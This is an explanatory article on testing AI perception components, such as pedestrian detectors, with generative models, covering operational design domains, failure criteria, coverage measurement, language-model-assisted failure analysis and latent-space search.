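# Using generative models to find failures of AI components before safety-critical use

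## AI components, their failures and what ordinary testing misses

An AI component is a trained model that performs one function inside a larger system. For example, a car's pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in camera images, and other parts of the car use the boxes to decide whether to brake. Developers usually judge such a component by counting its errors on a test set, a fixed collection of images with known correct answers. Since at least 2018, researchers have also used generative models (generators) to test components. A generator produces new images, video or other data that resemble its training data, so it can supply test inputs that nobody has recorded. Researchers aim to find the conditions in which a component fails before anyone's safety depends on it.

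*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector and includes nearly all of its safety paperwork. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object, the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes. Borg and colleagues treat the networks and rules as one component, which must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios where the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. It must also miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

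A failure is one input, or one sequence of inputs, on which a component or system breaks its stated requirement. For example, an image of a pedestrian three seconds from collision is a failure if SMIRK's detector returns nothing. A failure mode is a describable kind of failure that many inputs share, such as missing pedestrians who are half hidden. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines failure slightly more broadly, as a departure from specified or expected behaviour, and distinguishes it from the fault that causes it. Programmers can seldom trace a trained network's failure to a particular line of code, as they often can in ordinary software.

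Some failures appear only over time, and no single image shows them in full. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other, and the tracking software never established a path for her.

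Requirements apply within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component has to work. SMIRK's ODD covers only a single-lane rural road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. It excludes night, so missing a pedestrian at night would not violate SMIRK's requirements.

An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test results, reviews and measurements support the narrower claims. SMIRK's case includes 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts, even though it covers only a car on an empty road in good weather.

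### Why tracing requirements to code fits a learned model badly

Conventional standards for critical software require much more than testing. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the underlying verification as three checks. *Intent* means that the specifications capture the requirements, *correctness* means that the implementation matches the specifications, and *innocuity* means that anything else in the implementation is harmless.

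A reviewer can easily check SMIRK's time-to-collision rule by reading the requirement, then finding and checking the comparison with four seconds. The detector is much harder to review. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so the specification is little more than "identify pedestrians", and there is little for the intent check to examine. The running program is a general-purpose network with millions of weights, which are numbers set by training on examples. There is no detailed specification to compare these weights with. Because no individual weight comes from a requirement, the innocuity check would have to cover all of them.

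*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same break in aviation terms: a neural network has no low-level design to trace, because the training process and the weights replace source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also objects that neural networks are not deterministic, which seems a weaker argument, since a detector with frozen weights will normally return the same boxes for the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can predict those boxes from the requirements.

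The order of development differs too. Machine-learning teams train a model, study its errors, change the data and train again, while aviation standards expect finished documents before the next phase begins, a mismatch that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. Regulators are adapting their rules. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists the completeness of data sets, unintended behaviour and the limits of human comprehension among the problems its machine-learning guidance has to address. But as long as engineers cannot inspect the design in the old way, more of the safety argument has to rest on data and tests, so gaps in the tests matter more.

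### What a test set leaves out

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, identify three limitations of ordinary testing. Overall scores do not identify the conditions in which a model fails. A single dataset cannot easily cover every condition in which the model might work or fail. A single test set also seldom reveals a shift in conditions or a model's instability under small changes to its input. Another problem, not on their list, is that data on rare combinations of conditions is often dangerous or expensive to collect.

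SMIRK's results show how an average can hide a failure mode. On 139,526 internal test images, the detector found 99.86% of the pedestrians and missed 191. Of those misses, 169 were in the 778 images of partly hidden pedestrians, which made up about 0.6% of the test images. The detector missed 22% of the pedestrians in that group. Yet the component passed easily, because its overall miss rate within 50 metres was 0.28%, against a limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues saw the problem because they reported partly hidden pedestrians separately, as one of eight groups. This breakdown would not have revealed a failure mode that cut across all eight.

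Public benchmarks can also miss failures. Researchers usually rank pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, which leaves out people who are less than 65% visible or under 50 pixels tall. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, show that this rule can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They also collect published scores for ten detectors. The score is a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over nine levels of false alarms, so lower is better. On the reasonable subset, the detector APD scores 8.8% and Cascade R-CNN scores 9.2%, so someone choosing between them by this score would pick APD, even though it does worse on heavily hidden pedestrians (46.6% against 36.9%).

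Splitting the score by condition helps only if the data contain the condition. Ten conditions with three settings each already give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, and any real collection will lack most of them. Le Coz and colleagues note that earlier attempts to list the hazards for vision algorithms mostly showed how complex the task is. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tried an easier remedy and picked the 200 riskiest frames out of 1,000 real driving frames. This worked for conditions with enough frames in the pool. A vehicle probably hid a pedestrian in 61% of the selected frames, compared with 15% of a random sample. But the pool held only two night frames and three with glare. The selection included both night frames but could not add more.

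Collecting the missing combinations in the field is slow, and testers cannot ask people to step in front of cars, so they use dummies on closed tracks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported one such test in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph toward an adult dummy, using four outfits and three levels of road lighting. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 never slowed for a dummy in black with reflective strips on its limbs, a pattern much like that on road workers' clothing. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

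It was also hard to infer performance at one light level from performance at others. With the dummy in white, the Honda did not slow at all on an unlit road, slowed by 95% under 10 lux of light, and slowed by only 62% under 20 lux. The tests covered whole braking systems, and IIHS does not know why two of them struggled with the strips, so the fault may lie outside the detector. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), a release from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that these systems now avoid 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in 2019, though high-visibility clothing can still interfere with detection.

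A fixed test set also gives little warning of how a component will behave in conditions unlike those in which the data were collected. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three person detectors for search-and-rescue drones on clear daylight images, then tested them on images darkened in steps. Once the images had lost about 4.5 stops of exposure, roughly a dim dusk, none of the detectors found anyone. On 300 real night images, they found 2 of 759 people. An operator would have no way to notice, because a frame in which the detector missed everyone looks the same as a correctly searched empty one. The study is small, its two authors are at a high school, and its darkening filter only imitates night. Further training on darkened images recovered part of the loss on other darkened images, but the gain did not carry over to real night images. The test can also reveal failures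 only under the nine corruptions that Vinaykumar and Kamasani wrote by hand.

### How a generator produces an output

Generators can vary conditions without needing a separate filter for each. In the simplest case, a generator $G$ turns a vector $z$, a list of perhaps a few hundred random numbers, into an image $x = G(z)$. The latent space is the space of all such vectors. Nearby vectors usually give similar images, so a small step in the latent space can change a person's pose or the colour of a coat, whereas an equally small random change to the pixels would mostly add grain. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three families of generator for testing image classifiers.

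A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over short vectors, training draws a vector $z$ from that distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from $z$. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

$$\text{reconstruction error} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a standard normal one. The reconstruction error keeps the rebuilt images faithful. The divergence keeps the vectors together in one smooth region, so that a vector drawn from it at random will usually decode into something sensible. A tester can draw such a vector, or can encode a real photograph, shift its vector slightly and decode a variant of the photograph. VAE images tend to look less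 realistic than those of the other two families.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks: a generator that turns random vectors into images, and a discriminator that estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. After training, the tester needs only the generator. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so a tester can request a handwritten 9 and know what the classifier should answer. GAN images are often sharper than VAE images, but training can become unstable or end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Mode collapse is a serious problem for testing because a search can't find failures on images the generator never produces.

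A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds noise to real images in many small steps until almost nothing else remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To produce a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a picture emerges. The starting noise serves as the latent vector. Diffusion models are more stable to train than GANs and less prone to mode collapse, but they generate images more slowly because each image takes many passes through the network.

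Text comes in through one more network. In Stable Diffusion, a well-known text-to-image model, a text encoder turns a prompt such as "a pedestrian at night in heavy rain" into vectors, which steer the removal of noise at every step. (The steps work on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder produces the pixels at the end.) The usual technique is to estimate the noise twice, once with the prompt $p$ and once without it, and to exaggerate the difference:

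$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(z) + w\,\big(\varepsilon(z, p) - \varepsilon(z)\big).$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. A larger value makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety and sometimes their quality. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to create their starting images and 1.4 while varying them.

### Which gap each ability could close

Sampling on demand addresses both the missing conditions and the cost of collecting them. If a data set holds two night frames, a generator that has learned night scenes from other data can produce two thousand without anyone having to build a track. The other data are essential because a generator trained only on Hüger's 1,000 frames would have had the same two night frames to learn from.

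Controlled variation helps testers find which condition causes a failure and how far conditions can shift before it occurs. A tester can hold most of an image fixed, move along one direction in the latent space and see when the component's output changes. Le Coz and colleagues did this for handwritten digits with StyleGAN2, a GAN. Some directions that made their classifier fail deformed the shape of the digit, which standard noise and blur filters cannot do.

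Engineers learn very little from ten thousand images that a component fails on until somebody can describe what the images have in common. With a text-driven generator, the tester can ask for a pedestrian in reflective strips on an unlit road, and the prompt then serves as a description of any failures. The tester still needs to check that description against the images, because the generator may have left out part of the prompt.

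A generated image can also mislead a tester if it lacks either of two properties defined by Maryam and colleagues. The first is validity, which means that the image is a recognisable member of the task's input domain. The second is label preservation, which means that the correct answer for a changed image is still the one the tester assumes. Suppose a tester starts from an image of a 9 and moves through the latent space until the classifier answers 4. If the image is now a scribble, it is invalid, and the answer is not a failure of the classifier. If people also read the image as a 4, the classifier is right and the tester's label is wrong.

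### Finding failures and showing that few remain

A single valid failure inside the ODD is enough to show that the component can break its requirement there, and it makes no difference how the tester came upon it. Showing that few failures remain is a claim about a probability,

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\text{the component fails on } x],$$

where $P$ is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the component will meet in service. Bloomfield and Rushby set out what it takes to estimate this by testing. The tests must be a random sample from an accurate profile, the method of judging each result must be correct, and there must be enough tests, which for the failure rates expected of airliners would mean more than 100,000 years of running.

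A search with a generator deliberately departs from the operational profile to look where failures are dense. If 400 out of 1,000 generated images defeat a detector, its failure rate on the road could easily be thousands of times lower than 40%. A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret, because the component may be sound, the search may have been weak, or the generator may have been unable to make the images that matter.

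For conventional systems, engineers avoid part of this problem by inspecting the design, which gives them good reason to expect few faults before testing starts. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for learned components. They would rather put little trust in the component and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can check by ordinary means. They concede that this is difficult for perception, since a guard that depends on the locations of pedestrians will often need its own learned detector. Even their approach therefore requires knowing how detectors fail. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's evidence on a systematic grid of simulated scenarios, and regard search as a complement that could pinpoint weaknesses and guide changes to the system. This is a modest role, and the one that generated failures can fill without further argument about probabilities.

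The work follows a fairly fixed order. Engineers first define the operating conditions and decide what counts as a failure. They then search for failures with a generator, using latent vectors, text descriptions or whole sequences of events, and check that the failures are valid and also occur with real inputs. Next they group the failures, look for causes and test repairs. Finally, they estimate how often the component still fails and what the search has missed. They have evidence to present to a certifier only after completing these steps.

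## Defining the operating conditions and what counts as a failure

A generator needs more exact instructions than most ODDs contain. SMIRK's ODD requires clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, so anyone generating images of it must decide how much cloud counts as clear and how low the sun may be. They must also decide what the detector should do with each image, or nobody can tell whether a result is a failure.

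*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an operational design domain (ODD) into two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude. The ontology describes how the parameters affect one another, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often write down the ranges easily, but relations that depend on complex factors such as weather are almost impossible to define in advance, so hand-written ODDs tend to be incomplete.

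Christensen and his co-authors, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore build the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets an affinity function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at $x_i$ and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity of a new condition $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big),$$

and $x$ belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. This captures relations that no expert wrote down. It has a drawback for testing with generators, though. Rare conditions far from anything in the records fall outside the ODD, and those are often the conditions for which testers want a generator. An expert would still have to add them.

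What counts as a failure also depends on how engineers treat conditions the ODD doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only the listed conditions, from permissive ones, which include everything except the listed exclusions. If an ODD doesn't mention smoke, missing a pedestrian in smoke is a failure under a permissive definition but not under a restrictive one, because smoke is then outside the ODD.

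### Turning conditions into attributes and values

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a procedure for automatic trains that works equally well for cars. Engineers list the entities that can appear, give each entity attributes, and divide each attribute into a few classes with numerical limits. For example, a railway track is a series of parts, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Choosing one class for every attribute gives an abstract test case, such as "short, very curved, left". A program then makes the test case concrete by drawing numbers from the ranges of the chosen classes.

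If the generator takes text as input, the last step produces a text prompt instead. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) treats the ODD as a product of dimensions, $Z = Z_0 \times Z_1 \times \cdots$, and uses a template to turn each combination of values into a prompt. A template for pedestrians might have slots for clothing, weather, time of day and distance.

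Wiesbrock proposes dividing the attributes into classes fine enough that all the inputs in a class are about equally likely to make the component fail. By this rule, "pedestrian" is too coarse a class for SMIRK, whose detector had trouble mainly with partly hidden people. But engineers learn the failure rates only by testing, so in practice they have to revise the classes after each round. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

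Some combinations of conditions make no sense and must be removed. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) removed cases such as snow inside a house, which left 1,032 conditions for testing a dog classifier. They also removed sunshine at night, which occurs in the far north in summer. Leaving it out is harmless for a dog classifier but would be a mistake when testing a car sold in Norway.

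Wiesbrock also keeps track of how often the remaining combinations occur. The rule that it never snows in warm or hot weather becomes

$$P(\text{snow} \mid \text{warm or hot}) = 0.$$

Ruling out snow in warm weather must not change how often each occurs overall. Suppose it snows 3% of the time and is warm or hot 40% of the time. All the snow must then fall in the other 60%, so its probability in colder weather rises to $0.03/0.60 = 5\%$. Wiesbrock's algorithms make such corrections across the whole model and can also handle looser relations, such as the tendency of temperature to peak around midday. Engineers therefore need to supply only the rules and the overall frequencies, many of which weather services publish.

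### Stating a pass criterion

SMIRK's documents show how a requirement on the car becomes a criterion for its detector. The car must brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a hazard workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two ways to violate this requirement: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

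The detector therefore has limits on both kinds of error. It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce no more than one false detection per thousand images. It must also reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector for crossings. They checked the four-second collision threshold by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

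A limit such as 7% applies to a collection of images, so no single image can violate it. To search for failures, testers also need a criterion for judging each image. For SMIRK, they can use the broader requirement that it identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios.

The right form of criterion depends on what the component does. A classifier fails on an image if it returns the wrong class. A search works better with a graded measure, which also shows how close an image came to causing an error. *Identification of Systematic Errors* uses the loss

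$$L = 1 - f(y \mid x),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$ for image $x$. The loss is near 0 for a confident correct answer and near 1 for a confident mistake. Testers who want to compare conditions can generate many images of each and calculate the classifier's accuracy on them.

A person detector can miss someone, put a box in the wrong place or report someone who is not there, and one crowded image can contain all three errors. Testers therefore need a rule for matching boxes to people and a limit on each kind of error.

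SMIRK also requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. The camera takes ten images a second, so at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h the car moves about two metres between images. One missed image makes little difference, but the car would travel nearly ten metres over five in a row. Testers cannot check this criterion with images generated separately.

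In a closed-loop system, the component's output affects its later inputs. If the car brakes, the next images show the pedestrian farther away than they otherwise would. The failure criterion therefore has to cover the whole sequence of events. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets out 21 driving behaviours and combines them with ODD parameters to produce families of test scenarios, so each set of conditions comes with a statement of what the car must do.

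Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, give an example for an experimental NASA rover. Once the rover is on a designated path, it must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the core of this requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{on path} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{cone reached}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". A rover that is still crawling towards the cone has not yet broken the requirement, so the tester must also specify when a run ends.

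Component failures and system failures do not always coincide. A detector can miss a pedestrian in one image while the car still stops in time, and a car with a perfect detector can hit someone because it braked too late. Testers who record only collisions will overlook many detector errors, but they still need the collision records to tell which errors matter.

### Generated inputs have no trusted answer

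All these criteria compare the component's behaviour with a correct answer. Software engineers call the source of correct answers a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. People label the images in an ordinary test set in advance, but when an image is generated, the tester knows only what the generator was supposed to produce. The prompt may have specified one pedestrian at dusk, but the image could show two pedestrians, or a bush instead of a pedestrian.

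The simplest solution is to assume that each image shows what the prompt asked for, then filter the results. Le Coz and colleagues assume that each image contains a dog because the prompt asked for one. They then use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to discard images that better match the prompt for another condition. CLIP's mistakes therefore affect the test. If CLIP and the classifier both perform poorly on the same unusual images, the filter may discard the images on which the classifier fails.

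A simulator avoids the problem because its software sets each pedestrian's position. Borg and colleagues could score well over a hundred thousand SMIRK images this way, but they tested only on simulated scenes.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a component's outputs instead of comparing each output with a correct answer. For example, adding light drizzle to an image should not make a detector miss a pedestrian it had found, so a tester can compare its outputs for the two images without knowing how many people are present. Borg and colleagues describe two tools from 2018 that tested driving networks in a similar way. DeepTest applied a set of transformations to existing images, and DeepRoad used a GAN to produce realistic test images. However, a detector that misses the pedestrian in both images still passes the test. Wiesbrock also objects that these tests start from the developers'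 own data and so cannot reveal a bias in that data.

Testers can also run several networks on the same input and look for disagreements, as the 2017 tool DeepXplore does. If two classifiers give different answers, at least one must be wrong, but this comparison misses any mistake that both make. People can check the images that remain in doubt, which is practical for a few hundred suspected failures.

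### The DLR method for measuring coverage

Engineers also need to know which parts of the ODD their tests have reached. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD but does not specify how to demonstrate that coverage. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a five-step method and try it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its ODD has five parameters: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advisory.

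*Grouping* merges parameters that describe similar conditions. For example, type and intensity of precipitation could become one parameter. Engineers must check that the merger hides no difference that matters for safety. They can do this by temporarily splitting the group again and looking for new dangerous behaviour. VerticalCAS has so few parameters that Stefani and colleagues skipped grouping, so the case study does not test it.

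*Dependency analysis* identifies how the remaining parameters are related. Engineers can write relations that follow from physics as exact formulas, but they have to estimate statistical ones, such as the link between season and fog, from data. A statistical relation can show that some combinations of parameter values are unlikely, but engineers may drop these from the list of conditions to test only if the certification authority agrees.

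*Constraint definition* uses these relations to remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter. In VerticalCAS, an intruder far above or below cannot become a threat if little time remains. Stefani and colleagues assume that the intruder flies level, so only the system's own aircraft can close the gap. The largest altitude difference that still matters is then

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\big(1500,\; 100 + 3200\,\tau\big)\ \text{feet},$$

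where $\tau$ is the time to closest approach in minutes, 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision, and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest climb or descent. With ten seconds left, anything more than about 630 feet away drops out. From about 26 seconds, the whole altitude range of the ODD is relevant. A further constraint removes encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically.

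*Binning* divides each parameter into ranges, which should be narrower where small differences matter more for safety. In the case study, Stefani and colleagues used equal bins of 30 feet for altitude, 200 feet per minute for vertical speed and one second for time.

*Coverage testing* then counts the bins that the tests have reached. A bin here means one combination of ranges across all parameters, and the tests cover it if at least one data point falls inside. Coverage is

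$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{covered admissible bins}}{\text{all admissible bins}},$$

and the target is 1. The program also lists the missing bins, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios before they count again.

| Stage of the VerticalCAS study | Bins | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 | – | – |
| Previous advisory and intruder's vertical speed reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
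| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The constraints removed 60.2% of the 192,000 bins. The covered bins come from 1.97 million rows of older simulation data, which nobody had designed for coverage. The constraints exclude more than two thirds of the bins that those simulations reached. So a large number of tests had left nearly all of the relevant bins uncovered, and the engineers now have a list of them.

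By far the largest cut, from 55 million bins to 192,000, came from treating two parameters as fixed, so the result does not cover intruders that climb or descend. Stefani and colleagues maintain that the constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. The physics supports this for the altitude limit, but not obviously for the rule about aircraft moving apart. An aircraft that is descending away from an intruder might still receive a bad advisory to climb into its path, and with 40 seconds left it would have time to do so.

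They are more cautious about what a covered bin means. One data point shows only that the tests reached the bin, and the component may still behave wrongly elsewhere in it. They cite a model from conventional software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption affects the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these conditions. In VerticalCAS, for example, the previous advisory can influence the next one, but all nine of its values now share a single bin, so a fault that appears after only one of them could remain hidden at 100% coverage.

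This gap is much wider for cameras, because a bin such as "rain, dusk, pedestrian at 30 metres" contains countless different images, whereas five numbers completely describe a VerticalCAS input. The method also requires parameters with a natural order. Engineers can convert time of day into brightness, but the method does not yet handle parameters such as a pedestrian's type of clothing, which have no natural order.

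Wiesbrock would object that this kind of coverage ignores how often each condition occurs. He imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. He puts the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany at about four to three, which makes the right figure there 90.7%. Stefani and colleagues accept that equal weighting can direct effort to unlikely conditions.

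The two approaches can share the same tests. If engineers know the probability $p_b$ of each bin and measure the accuracy $a_b$ within it, they can calculate the overall accuracy as $\sum_b p_b\,a_b$. This works only if every bin with non-negligible probability contains tests, which the coverage count checks. It also requires many tests per bin, because a single image is not enough to estimate accuracy.

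### Using language models to suggest failure modes

Attributes and bins cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Safety engineers have two standard methods for identifying what might go wrong. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work down to its possible causes, using an AND gate to join causes that must all occur and an OR gate where any one is enough. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with each part of a system and work out how it could fail and what would follow. Both methods are slow, so several groups have tried to speed them up with language models, which can read design documents and propose failures in seconds.

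*Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, Habli and McDermid, 2024) describes FLAGPT, a version of GPT-4 built at the University of York with written instructions for analysing how a system could fail and drawing the result as a fault tree. The researchers did not train the model further. *Part one* (Clegg, 2024) describes the aim as a "straw man analysis" for a safety analyst to challenge and improve.

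Researchers tested FLAGPT on short descriptions of four systems, analysing each 15 to 20 times: a gas leak response system, a tank with overfill protection, an aircraft's wheel brakes and a cabin air supply. FLAGPT did reasonably well on the two simpler systems, the gas leak response and the brakes, but it never included the emergency brake as an extra layer of protection until someone prompted it. An acceptable analysis typically took five to ten attempts at correction, and the errors could change from one run to the next.

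The most instructive error was in the fault tree for the cabin air supply. The aircraft needs both of its air-conditioning packs, so the loss of either one is a failure and the tree needs an OR gate. FLAGPT always used an AND gate, even though its text correctly explained that both packs were necessary. The researchers suspect that the word "both" in the description caused the error. If each pack fails independently with probability 0.001, the OR gate gives a failure probability of about 0.002, while the AND gate gives 0.000001, which is about 2,000 times too low.

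Clegg and colleagues give no overall score because they know of no objective way to grade a failure analysis. They call the output "fast, flawed" first drafts, and report that most people in their research group would still rather correct a draft than start from nothing. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the particular errors may be out of date. The study's other finding, which probably still applies, is that correction worked when the analyst already understood the system. An analyst without that knowledge would have had little reason to trust the result.

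Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, measured performance more directly. They gave general-purpose language models several diagrams of automotive systems and asked them to extract the components and the signals between them, predict failure modes and causes, and score each risk for severity, frequency and ease of detection. They compared the results with answers validated by an expert with over 12 years of experience. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70–90% accurate on the risk scores. Poor diagrams made the output noticeably worse, and the models could not reliably invent new ways to detect a failure. The 92% figure measures how well the models read a diagram, which is easier than thinking of every way the system could fail.

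Design documents also contain limited information about how a learned component behaves. If a diagram shows that a camera feeds a pedestrian detector and that the brakes depend on the detector, a language model can work out that a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision. But it could not tell from the diagram that the detector struggles with reflective strips. Analyzing the design helps engineers see which errors matter, but they have to look elsewhere for the conditions that cause them.

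Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu of NASA's Ames Research Center propose linking these activities in one chain. One part, REACT, would start with a requirement in ordinary English. A language model would write several precise versions, one for each possible meaning, and the engineer would choose between them by accepting or rejecting example sequences of events. Other software would then translate the chosen version into temporal logic, check it for conflicts with other requirements and produce test cases.

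The SemaLens component would turn those test cases into images and videos with a diffusion model, and use CLIP to measure how many relevant features, such as kinds of weather, a set of images covers. Mavridou and colleagues describe their work as a research idea. They follow the rover requirement through the chain, ending with a monitor that uses CLIP to judge whether each camera image shows the path or the cone. On one short sequence of images, the monitor reported that the rover had met the requirement from the third image onward. This example shows how the parts would fit together, but the paper does not test how often any of them makes mistakes. Rakow's *AI-Based Engineering* sets out a similar plan, also untested, in which generative models suggest scenarios and hidden assumptions and formal methods check them.

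### Whether plausible suggestions count as evidence

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, doubt that language models belong in this work at all. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* surveys 14 works that propose using language models for assurance cases. Eight of them described a study of whether the idea works, and Graydon and Lehman found none of the eight convincing. Some asked a model questions about notation whose answers are in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce an argument that people had written, but the examples were small, came from academic papers, and were old enough to have been in the model's training data.

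Graydon and Lehman's deeper objection is that a language model produces text without regard for whether it is true. A fluent paragraph about a hazard is therefore no evidence that the hazard exists, or that the list of hazards is complete. Developers usually reply that a person will check the output, but Graydon and Lehman answer that supervising a machine's analysis is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They also worry that automation will tempt engineers to skip the thinking, which is the hard part and accounts for most of the cost. A checklist of common failures might help as much, with less risk.

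*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) uses a language model to generate defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim in an assurance case. An engineer then investigates each doubt. An invented doubt wastes some of the engineer's time, which is less serious than an invented reassurance that could get someone killed. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated doubts. Eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to them. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. People and the model each found doubts that the other had missed.

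These results show that practitioners find such suggestions useful, but the doubts they adopted may not have been correct, and eight people are too few to establish how well engineers supervise a model. In testing, however, engineers can check a suggestion directly instead of judging how plausible it sounds. If the suggestion is that a detector misses pedestrians carrying umbrellas, a tester can generate a few hundred images of such pedestrians, check that the images show what was intended and run the detector on them. The result of that test provides the evidence, regardless of whether the idea came from a language model, an engineer or an accident report.

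Graydon and Lehman's objection still applies fully to failure modes that a language model omits, because its list cannot prompt tests for them. A long, sensible list may also make engineers less inclined to look for more. Testers can therefore use the list as a starting point, but covering everything on it does not justify stopping. Finding failures that nobody has named requires a search that does not depend on a list.

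## Searching a generator's latent space for misclassified images

In a latent search, a program changes a generator's latent vector, produces the image, runs the classifier on it and uses the result to choose the next change. The search needs no list of suspected failure modes and can reach anything the generator can produce, including conditions that no engineer has named. Someone still has to look at the images and work out what went wrong.

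### Why latent changes differ from pixel changes

Random pixel changes mostly add grain because they almost never form a coherent pattern. Tilting a handwritten digit in a 28 by 28 pixel image, for example, means changing hundreds of the 784 pixels in a particular pattern. A generator has learned from its training images which pixels vary together, so changing one or a few latent numbers can tilt the whole digit.

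Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, use an 8 and a 3 to illustrate the difference between interpolating in latent space and blending pixels. Moving in steps from the 8's latent vector to the 3's turns the 8 into a mixture of the two digits and then into a 3. Blending the pixels of the two images only superimposes the digits.

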